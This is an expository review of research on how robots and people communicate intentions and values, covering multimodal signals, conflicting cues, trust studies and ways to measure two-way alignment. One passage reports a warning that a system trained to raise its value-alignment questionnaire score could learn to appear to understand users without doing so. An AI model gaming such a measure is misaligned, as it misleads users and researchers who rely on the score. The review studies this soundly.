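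If people had misunderstood the text and the voice for unrelated reasons, about 98 percent should have understood at least one of them. Since accuracy didn't rise, the same people probably misunderstood both. Hearing "ROBOT CROSSING" as well as reading it wouldn't help a participant who wasn't sure what it implied. Cohen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that processing several signals at once took extra effort.

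Repetition can help when each signal is imprecise in its own way. In *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task* (Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues, 2025), 28 people sat opposite a real humanoid robot with a touchscreen between them. The robot moved its hand toward a point on the screen but stopped after 60 or 80 percent of the distance, and participants touched the point they thought it was aiming for. They were significantly more accurate when the robot used both its arm and its head to indicate the point than when it used only one.

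When the robot used only its arm, people guessed too far to one side, and adding the head largely corrected this. People responded fastest when the robot used only its head, and adding the arm made them slower but more accurate.

A home robot's channels are likely to fail separately, since a running tap can drown out its voice and a cupboard door can hide its screen. Marge, Espy-Wilson and Ward (2020), in *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots*, recommend partly redundant channels for this reason. They note that a robot can perform well in a demonstration with words alone, but only if the designers tightly control the setting and the user. An online video is also a controlled setting, so it probably understates the value of a backup channel.

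### Supporting speech with gaze and pointing

In *Advantages of Multimodal versus Verbal-Only Robot-to-Human Communication*, Schreiter, Morillo-Mendez and colleagues (2023) seated a small humanoid robot on a larger mobile robot as a "mock driver". In a corridor, the driver asked 25 people to load a box onto a robotic forklift and then told them which side to pass on. In an open room, a driver on a different robot told nine people where to go next. Sometimes the driver only spoke, and sometimes it also made eye contact, turned its head and pointed.

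Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, which recorded how soon after an instruction they looked at the object or place it referred to. Gaze and pointing cut this time from 2.3 to 1.2 seconds in the corridor and from 2.5 to 1.2 seconds in the room. Both differences were statistically significant, although the test statistics suggest that the corridor comparison used recordings from far fewer than 25 people. The experiments can't show whether the head movements or the pointing shortened the time.

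Participants also looked more at the driver and less at the mobile robot when the driver used gaze and pointing. In the room, each look at the driver lasted 278 milliseconds on average, compared with 212 with speech alone, but in the corridor the difference was negligible. Schreiter and colleagues see the extra attention to the driver as a sign of engagement, but it could also be a drawback, because a person watching the driver's face isn't watching the forklift. Trust ratings were the same with and without the gestures.

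The mock driver later appeared in a study that compared video with real life. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, showed its signals to 97 people online and to 139 visitors at a science museum in Munich. The robot used either a strip of lights or the driver's speech, gaze and gestures. People interpreted the signals correctly 65 percent of the time online but only 35 percent of the time in the museum. With both settings combined, the shares who recognised three of the messages were:

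| Message | Lights | Speech, gaze and gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

The lights lost more of their effectiveness in the museum than the driver did. Noise, distractions and awkward viewing angles probably contributed. Video can therefore exaggerate the effectiveness of some signals more than others, so the ranking Cohen and colleagues found might also change with a real robot.

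In another test, when an obstacle blocked the robot's way, 77 percent of people recognised an error from a red light, 54 percent from the driver's speech and gestures, and 28 percent from the gestures alone. However, the driver had asked people to clear the way, and the possible answers didn't include a request for help. Someone who understood the driver correctly might have answered that it "tried to get attention". The light was red for both an error and an obstacle, so people couldn't tell from it what to do.

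These results also come from people who were new to the signals, while a household user would have months to learn what a robot's lights mean. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026) tested a robot cat that communicated through icons, cat sounds and lights. With all three, participants interpreted a median of 62 percent of the messages correctly. The icons worked better than the sounds, and people improved in a second round, especially when they could see the icons.

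### When another channel gets in the way

Habibian and colleagues warn that extra channels can confuse people and reduce their trust. They cite *Effects of Gaze and Speech in Human-Robot Medical Interactions* (Diethelm, Hansen and colleagues, 2021), a survey about a robot that takes blood samples. People viewed the robot more positively when it explained itself in speech and more negatively when it used only eye gaze. This result is better evidence against relying on gaze alone than against adding gaze to speech.

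The evidence is clearer that one channel can physically interfere with another. In *Exploring How People with Expressive Aphasia Interact with and Perceive a Social Robot*, six participants (55 percent) reported that the noise of the robot's moving arms made its speech harder to understand. People with expressive aphasia have difficulty producing language, often after a stroke.

Speech also takes time. In the pilots with medical teams, participants rummaged through drawers while they waited for the robot to finish sentences such as "EPI [epinephrine] is in drawer 1". In *Older adults' communication with an interactive humanoid robot*, participants disliked waiting for the robot's delayed responses. A warning about the laptop should probably be one or two words, with any explanation afterwards.

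Delay may also explain a result about messages from people to a robot. In *What Communication Modalities Do Users Prefer in Real Time HRI?* (Novanda, Salem and colleagues, 2016), 16 adults taught arm movements for the nursery rhyme "Hickory Dickory Dock" to a child-sized robot, using voice, gestures, touch, or voice and gestures together. They rated how well the robot had followed their instructions highest for touch, at 4.43 out of 5, and lowest for voice and gestures together, at 3.43.

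Novanda and colleagues suggest that the combination scored poorly because the robot responded to gestures immediately but waited for the end of each spoken command. They didn't test this explanation. Participants always used the combination last, so tiredness or boredom could also have affected the ratings, and the overall difference between the four methods wasn't quite significant (p = .069). Touch, rather than the combination, scored lowest for enjoyment, perhaps because people worried about breaking the robot's stiff arms.

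People may also rate a robot more highly for using channels that convey nothing useful. Novanda and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people evaluated a robot more positively when it gestured as it spoke, even if the gestures didn't match its words. A designer who relies on ratings could end up with a robot that people like but misunderstand.

### Users who miss a channel or read it differently

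Dividing content between channels works only if the user has access to all of them. If the arm shows its path in a headset and gives its warnings by voice, a blind user misses the path and a deaf user misses the warnings, so both need the content repeated in a channel they can use. A user who can't reach the arm or press a button quickly also needs earlier warnings and another way to respond, such as a spoken "stop".

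The meaning of a signal can depend on culture. *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that matching cues strengthen a message and contradictory ones cause confusion, as when someone shakes their head while saying "yes". Shaking the head means "no" in most cultures but not all, so a robot that combined these cues could seem consistent in one country and contradictory in another.

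The mock driver shook its head to signal an error, and more than 80 percent of the participants in both the online and museum groups came from Europe. Lúčny and colleagues tested only native Slovak speakers aged 18 to 35, and Cohen and colleagues say they didn't model cultural differences. Familiar conventions can also fail in a new setting. The robot's turn lights imitated a car's indicator, but only a third of people understood them.

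### When the arm contradicts the voice

A robot might say "I'll keep clear of the laptop" while moving its arm toward it. Experiments on conflicting signals suggest that people might believe either the words or the movement.

In *Speech and Gaze Conflicts in Collaborative Human-Robot Interactions*, Admoni, Datsikas and Scassellati (2014) had a small robot ask 22 people to select one of nine blocks. On a third of trials, the robot looked at a different block from the one it named. Participants followed the speech on 99.7 percent of all trials. Compared with trials where the robot didn't look at any block, they responded about a quarter of a second faster when it looked at the right block and no slower when it looked at the wrong one. In an earlier video study they describe, contradictory gaze did slow people down, but those participants had to judge whether sentences were true. Admoni and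 colleagues got the same pattern when they repeated their experiment with a human actor, so the task probably explains the difference between the studies.

Gaze only hints at what the robot means, though, whereas the arm's movement can knock over the laptop. A closer parallel is a self-driving car that signals it will stop and then doesn't. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, put 60 people in a room-sized simulator where they could walk across a virtual road. Some of the approaching cars had a pulsing band of light that meant they were giving way. After 18 trials in which every car showing the light gave way, one showed it but kept going at about 48 kilometres per hour, and 35% of participants walked onto the road.

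*Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* (Lee et al., 2024) reports that pedestrians rely on cues such as speed and stopping distance when they encounter ordinary cars. A reliable light seems to have led some people to pay less attention to these cues. Similarly, a user who has heard the robot make many accurate promises might stop watching its arm.

Cohen and colleagues included conflicting signals in their videos, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot's body turned left. People were less confident than when the signals agreed, especially if body language contradicted another channel, but no less confident than when there was no signal. Cohen and colleagues don't report which signal people followed. People may also take a contradiction as dishonesty, as if the robot's body had accidentally revealed its true thoughts, according to *Nichtverbales Verhalten sozialer Roboter* (2023),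 a German review of robots' nonverbal behaviour.

The user should judge how likely a collision is from the reliability of each signal, but the decision to stop the robot also depends on how bad a collision would be. Suppose the robot's promises to avoid the laptop are right 99 percent of the time. The arm starts toward the laptop on 10 percent of the trips where it avoids a collision, because some safe routes begin that way, and on 80 percent of the trips where it hits the laptop. When the user sees the arm heading for the laptop, the probability of a collision rises from 1 percent to about 7 percent. The promise is still very likely to be true, but if a collision would be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the user should stop the arm because the risk is above 2 percent.

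If every route to the shelf starts toward the laptop, the user learns nothing from the movement and the risk stays at 1 percent. The robot could explain this in advance, for example by saying "I'll start toward the laptop, then go round it".

The user can check this promise within seconds, as people could in the experiments with turns, crossings and blocks. A statement about values is harder to check because the relevant choice may rarely come up. If the robot says "I'd take 3 seconds longer to stay 30 centimetres farther away", it might be weeks before a trip offers that choice, and until then the user can easily go on believing a false statement. The channel that works best for announcing a turn may not be the best for explaining a trade-off, and none of these experiments tested that.

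The user also can't tell from the contradiction what has gone wrong. The robot may give the laptop too little weight, or it may have the right weights but be wrong about where the laptop is. Its speech may also come from a program that has no access to the planned path. Pushing the arm away protects the laptop in every case, but the robot learns the right lesson only if its weights are wrong. A robot that is wrong about where the laptop is could conclude from the push that the user wants more clearance, and take needlessly long detours from then on. Before the robot learns from the push, it should show the user where it thinks the laptop is.

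## Whether the two sides come to understand each other, and how this is measured

After a user corrects a robot, the robot may have learned the wrong lesson, and the user may be wrong about what it learned. To find out whether they understand each other, a researcher has to test both how well the robot has learned what the user wants and how well the user understands what the robot has learned.

One way to measure mutual understanding is to test the user and the robot on choices that never came up during teaching. Suppose a detour would take 8 seconds longer and add 30 centimetres of clearance from the laptop. The user decides which route they want and predicts which one the robot would take. The robot picks a route using its current estimate of the user's weights. Over 20 such choices, the researcher counts how often the robot picked the route the user wanted and how often the user correctly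 predicted the robot's pick. Two-way alignment requires both counts to be high, and either can be low on its own.

The user's score can be misleading. A user who has learned nothing about the robot and assumes it shares their wishes will predict it correctly whenever it does. If the robot picks what the user wants 18 times out of 20, this user also scores 18. To tell whether users know what the robot has learned or are just assuming, researchers need to test them with a robot that has the wrong values.

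Task success, satisfaction and trust are each distinct from understanding. A robot with the wrong weights will still deliver the cup as the user hoped if the shortest route stays clear of the laptop. Satisfaction may depend on comfort, as in the chair-assembly experiment, where the robot learned most accurately with the headset and wristband but people preferred the monitor. Trust can fall as understanding improves. A user who learns from the display that the robot puts speed first should trust it less, so a good display could score poorly on a trust questionnaire.

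### The Scout Exploration Game

Yuan and colleagues measured understanding in both directions with the Scout Exploration Game, in which a person commands three robot scouts. The scouts must cross a map of 20 by 20 tiles and can see what is on a tile only when they get close. They have four goals, which are saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting gold. A panel shows the commander how much each goal matters, in percentages that add up to 100. The scouts can't see the panel and start with an estimate of 25 percent for each goal.

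In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts then update their estimate of the percentages and move. A scout whose route is rejected makes a new plan without asking again, so the commander can't steer it by rejecting routes until it proposes the right one.

The scouts propose the routes they currently consider best, not the ones that would teach them the most. This lets the commander see what they believe. If the devices matter and all three proposals ignore them, the commander knows something is wrong. Yuan and colleagues also thought that asking about the most uncertain routes would make the scouts seem unreliable.

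The scouts interpret replies both literally and pragmatically. The literal part uses a version of the Boltzmann formula. For each proposal, the scouts compare f, the average outcome of the plans that include it, with f′, the average outcome of the plans that don't:

P(accept) = exp(β × θᵀf) ÷ (exp(β × θᵀf) + exp(β × θᵀf′))

Here θ is the list of percentages. Suppose a detour would gain one unit of device investigation and lose one unit of time, and β is 4. A commander who gives devices 60 percent and time 10 percent would accept the detour with probability 0.88, while one with those percentages reversed would accept it with probability 0.12. So if the commander accepts, the scouts raise their estimate for devices and lower it for time.

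The pragmatic part assumes that the commander also chooses replies to teach the scouts. Suppose the scouts' estimate for time is 40 percent, and one set of replies would raise it to 45 and another to 55. If the true figure were 60, the commander would probably choose the second set. If the scouts receive the first set, they can therefore infer that the true figure is probably below 50. The method is simpler than the pragmatic-pedagogic solution because it assumes only that the commander has a literal learner in mind.

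The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a sentence about each route's main benefit, such as saving time. The third saw this sentence plus a fuller explanation of what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimates of the percentages were changing. The scouts learned in the same way in every group, so the experiment can measure the effect of the explanations but not of pragmatic interpretation.

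Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, written τ, measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose the commander's true order of four goals is time, devices, exploration, gold, and the scouts' order is devices, time, exploration, gold. Of the six pairs of goals, five are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0 on average.

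| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' estimate compared with the true values (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Did people's estimates of the scouts' values improve? | No | Yes | Yes |
| When people's estimates levelled off | No improvement | 75% of the way through | 50% of the way through |
| Average length of the game | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

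If there are no ties, a τ of 0.2 means 60 percent of the pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0.5 means 75 percent are. The scouts learned significantly more from people who saw explanations, and the difference appeared by a quarter of the way through the game. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

To measure how well participants understood the scouts, the game had them set four sliders every two rounds to the percentages they thought the scouts were using. People who saw only proposals were no better at this at the end than at the start. From the halfway point, those with full explanations were significantly more accurate than both other groups. Trust did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake.

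These results are good evidence that explanations help in both directions. One weakness is that Kendall's τ compares the order of the goals but not their weights. If the true percentages are 60, 20, 15 and 5 and the scouts estimate 28, 26, 24 and 22, τ is 1, a perfect score, even though the commander values time three times as much as devices and the scouts value them almost equally. Scouts with a perfect score could therefore make trade-offs that the commander would reject.

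Some participants may also have assumed that the scouts agreed with them. Anyone who set the sliders to their own percentages would have been more accurate in the groups with explanations, because the scouts' estimates were closer to those percentages there. Such an assumption can't easily explain why full explanations did better than brief ones, since the scouts learned about equally well in those two groups. But the full explanations described how the scouts' estimates were changing, so part of their advantage may just show that participants had read the explanations.

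The analysis also excluded 32 of the 167 students who passed the initial test. Nineteen failed attention checks during the game, and the researchers removed 13 more because their alignment scores were outliers, which left 45 in each group. Removing students because of their scores makes each group look more consistent than it was, and may exclude those who misunderstood the scouts most.

### Why better understanding did not lead to better feedback

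People who saw full explanations knew more about what the scouts had misunderstood, but their feedback was not significantly more useful. Yuan and colleagues suggest that following three scouts and a map may have left these participants too little attention to use the extra detail. They probably read at least some of it, because they spent about 10 minutes longer on the game than people with brief explanations, for nearly the same number of rounds.

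The other possibility is that the replies were too limited. Three yes-or-no answers allow only eight combinations. Someone who knows that the scouts overvalue gold by 20 points would reject a detour to collect gold, but so would someone who only knows that the detour is for gold.

A further experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. If commanders could say "gold matters much less than that", and full explanations then helped the scouts learn more, the limited replies were probably the problem. If full explanations helped only when there was one scout to follow instead of three, attention was probably the problem. The game's sliders could have let commanders send precise corrections, but participants used them only to report what they thought the scouts believed, and the scouts never received these answers.

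The channels were the same for everyone. The scouts communicated through text and a map, and the commander replied with buttons. Fuller explanations contained more text but didn't add a modality. The study therefore supports two-way communication but offers no evidence about adding speech, gesture or touch. Yuan and colleagues left other modalities to future work, along with the question of whether better alignment improves task performance.

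Participants could also read their values from a panel, whereas the user of a robot arm has to work them out.

### When alignment increases trust

The scouts could do little harm, which may be why understanding them better didn't affect trust. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied a task with more at stake. A person searches a series of sites in a town, some of which contain gunmen. At each site, a robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Using the vehicle takes extra time, but going in without it means losing health points if there is a gunman. The person and the robot each have weights for health and time that add up to 1.

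The first study was a simulation in which an injury and a delay each carried a penalty of 10 points before weighting. Someone with a health weight of w should therefore use the vehicle when the probability of a gunman exceeds (1 − w) ÷ w. For a person with a weight of 0.7, that threshold is 43 percent. A robot with a weight of 0.5 has a threshold of 100 percent and would never recommend the vehicle, so the two disagree only when the probability is above 43 percent. Accordingly, mismatched weights did little damage to trust when the overall risk was low, but a lot when it was high.

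The simulation is useful for showing when misalignment should reduce trust, but it can't prove that the effect exists, because something close to it is already built into the simulation's model of trust. Simulated people trust the robot more when its recommendation turns out at least as well, judged by their own weights, as the alternative would have.

It also shows that alignment doesn't guarantee trust. When an extremely cautious person worked with an equally cautious robot, trust was generally very low. The robot recommended the vehicle in case the site was dangerous, but the person judged that advice by the outcome. When the risk was low, the site was usually safe, so the vehicle seemed like a waste of time.

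Bhat and colleagues then tested 24 students at a high level of risk, with gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites in each mission. Every student worked with three robots:

| | Learns nothing about the person | Learns the person's weights but keeps its own | Learns the person's weights and adopts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Choices that matched the robot's advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
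| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Trust, agreement and workload differed significantly, but performance didn't. Participants could see the estimated level of threat and make good decisions without the robot, so better advice had little effect on the outcome. One robot learned people's weights and used them to predict their trust and choices, but still based its advice on its own weights. Participants trusted it about as little as they trusted the robot that learned nothing.

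The benefit also depends on how wrong the robot's starting weights are. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment and another in which 30 people used robots that started with typical weights from earlier participants. With these starting weights, average trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 for all three robots. People were less willing to rely on the robot that adopted their weights than on the one that learned nothing, perhaps because its changes made it harder to predict.

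Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, had already found higher trust in the adapting robot among 12 students. They were still collecting data, so these students may be among the 24. The human evidence that adaptation increases trust in this task may therefore come from only 24 people at one level of risk. The claim that the benefit depends on risk comes from the simulation alone.

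A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) had similar results. Each robot assumed that its partner either liked or disliked taking risks, and some of these assumptions were wrong. People rated a robot as less trustworthy when it had misjudged them, and their trust in it declined over time.

All of these experiments concern how well the robot's values match the person's. Trust ratings can't show whether participants knew what the robot valued, so the experiments don't measure this half of two-way alignment.

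### What the measures miss

No single measure covers both directions:

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the robot's weights, or regret | How close the robot is to the person's values | What the person thinks the robot has learned |
| Predicting the robot's choices | Whether the person knows what it will do | Whether they know why, or only assume that it agrees with them |
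| Estimating the robot's weights | Whether the person knows its priorities | Whether they can predict its behaviour |
| Questionnaire | How well the person feels they understand | Whether they are right |
| Gaze | Where the person is looking | What they conclude |
| Physiological signals | Changes in effort or trust as they happen | What the person believes about the robot |

Researchers can measure the robot's understanding by comparing its weights or its behaviour with the correct ones. Habibian and colleagues point out that nearly correct weights don't guarantee correct behaviour, so researchers often measure regret as well. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes related work by Sanneman and Shah, who used factor analysis to study how well an agent's reward function matched people's goals. They identified two factors, feature alignment and policy alignment.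 A robot arm could have nearly the right weight for the laptop and still choose the wrong route when two routes are almost equally good. It could also have the wrong weight and choose the right route because no better one was available.

Cosine similarity between written descriptions is less reliable than either measure, because it can miss a reversed meaning.

A prediction test of the person's understanding has a right answer, but a test with few scenes may not cover the trade-off that matters. Asking for the weights directly, as in the Scout Exploration Game, is a closer test of whether the person understands the values. It may also change what it measures, because participants who have to estimate the scouts' percentages every two rounds will probably think about those percentages more than they otherwise would.

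Questionnaires are easier to use. The 16 participants in *CoRI* (2025), a study of robots that explain their movements as they touch people, rated statements such as "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action." The ratings can show that an explanation made people feel better informed. But confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Repeated signals from the four-legged Spot robot made people surer of its next action but no better at predicting it.

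Even an established questionnaire may not measure what its name suggests. Researchers often test situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what will happen next. Habibian and colleagues cite a study of people operating a robot remotely. In that study, one test of situational awareness was related more to visual and spatial attention than to performance, while another was the best predictor of performance.

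*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire specifically about values. Its 13 statements cover value understanding, which is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user, and value manifestation, which is whether its actions reflect this. Scores differed between a self-driving car that turned cautiously across traffic and one that took a risk, and between an AI travel agent that planned a trip to London in England and one that chose London, Ontario by mistake. In both comparisons, the difference was much larger for manifestation than for understanding.

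Scores on the two parts correlated with trust at 0.64 and 0.60, so perceived alignment is related to trust but isn't the same thing. The scale measures people's impressions, so a user who correctly sees that the arm has the wrong weights should give it a low score, and one who hasn't noticed may give it a high one. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise its score could learn to appear to understand people without actually doing so. A high score is therefore most informative alongside a measure of the robot's actual weights, because a high score with wrong weights means the user has been misled.

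Interviews have the same limitation. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system showed participants its picture of their values, and they accepted, revised or rejected it. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. This shows that the system was persuasive, but people can be persuaded by an inaccurate picture.

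Trust is an even less direct measure of understanding, because many other things affect it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) varied four properties of a simulated team over 2,430 runs. The robot's reliability accounted for 17 percent of the variation in trust, and its transparency for 8 percent. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but a real robot could also gain trust by making fewer mistakes, without its user understanding it any better.

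Researchers can record gaze and physiological signals without interrupting the task. Habibian and colleagues describe studies that estimated trust from brain activity and skin conductance, and workload from eye movements and heart rate, but they note that researchers don't yet know how such signals relate to a person's understanding of the robot. A user who looks at the upper shelf may know that the arm is heading there, or may just be checking for space. Researchers also can't tell from a faster heartbeat whether the user thinks the robot undervalues the laptop.

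The way people teach a robot can also indicate whether they understand it. After Merker and colleagues had the robot name the feature it was unsure about, participants' demonstrations varied more in the other features, which suggests that they had understood the message and stopped concentrating on everything at once. Researchers can gather this evidence without asking participants extra questions, but it shows only that people knew what the robot was unsure about, not that they knew which weights it had learned.

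### The missing experiment

The Scout Exploration Game study did not test whether extra channels change how well the human and the robot understand each other, and later work has not tested this either. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), which shares one author with that study, describes a robot that learns household preferences from instructions and from adjustments people make in daily life. This adds to the ways a robot can learn about a person.

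To test the effect of the communication channels, researchers would need to keep the person's values and the robot arm's beliefs the same while changing the channels each uses. Participants could reply to the arm either in speech alone or in speech and gesture. The arm could explain itself either in text alone or in text with a visual display and a wristband. Combining these options gives four groups.

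Every participant would start with the same values, such as 60 points for clearance, 30 for the right shelf and 10 for speed. Every robot would start with the same mistaken belief about those values, perhaps giving 70 percent probability to weights of 20, 30 and 50, and 30 percent to weights of 40, 30 and 30. Before any teaching, the robot would communicate this belief and participants would predict its choices in new scenes. Participants who assumed that the robot agreed with them would predict badly, because its belief is wrong.

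Participants would then correct the robot, with each group giving the same number of signals. One group might give two sentences and another a sentence and a gesture. If people with two channels gave more signals, they might teach the robot more only because they had given it more evidence. The researchers would measure the error in the robot's weights and its regret in new scenes. Finally, the robot would communicate its new belief, and participants would predict its choices again. The robots would have learned different things by then, so all participants should also see the same prepared update.

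The hardest part of the comparison is keeping the content the same across groups. Text can state that the robot would accept 3 more seconds for 30 more centimetres, and a display can show the two routes with their times, but a wristband can't express this trade-off. A wristband can signal doubt, so the group with text alone should receive the same alert as a flashing word. A gesture can pick out the laptop but can't show how much it matters. If gestures helped, the researchers would need to check whether the robot had learned the weights better or only identified the object better.

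The experiment should also vary how attentive the user is and how risky the task is. A wristband is most likely to help when the user is looking elsewhere, and the simulation with the gunmen suggests that mismatched values matter most when the risk is high. A test with an attentive user and a low-risk task, such as one involving an empty cup, could miss both effects.

An experiment to test whether adding gestures helps would need many more people than most of the studies so far. If gestures improved scores by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, the researchers would need about 126 participants across four groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If gestures had this benefit only when the robot also used a display and a wristband, detecting the difference would take about 500. The experiments with the chair and the wristband had 12 and 10 participants. Each person tried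 every condition, which makes a small sample more informative, but what people learn about a robot in one condition may carry over to the next.

Assigning values to participants makes the results easy to score, but it means they don't have to work out what they want. Another group of participants should therefore use their own values, which the researchers could estimate beforehand from repeated choices between routes. Some of these people will choose inconsistently, so even a perfect robot could not predict all their choices. Before attributing the remaining errors to the robot or its channels, the researchers would have to measure this inconsistency by giving people the same choices twice.
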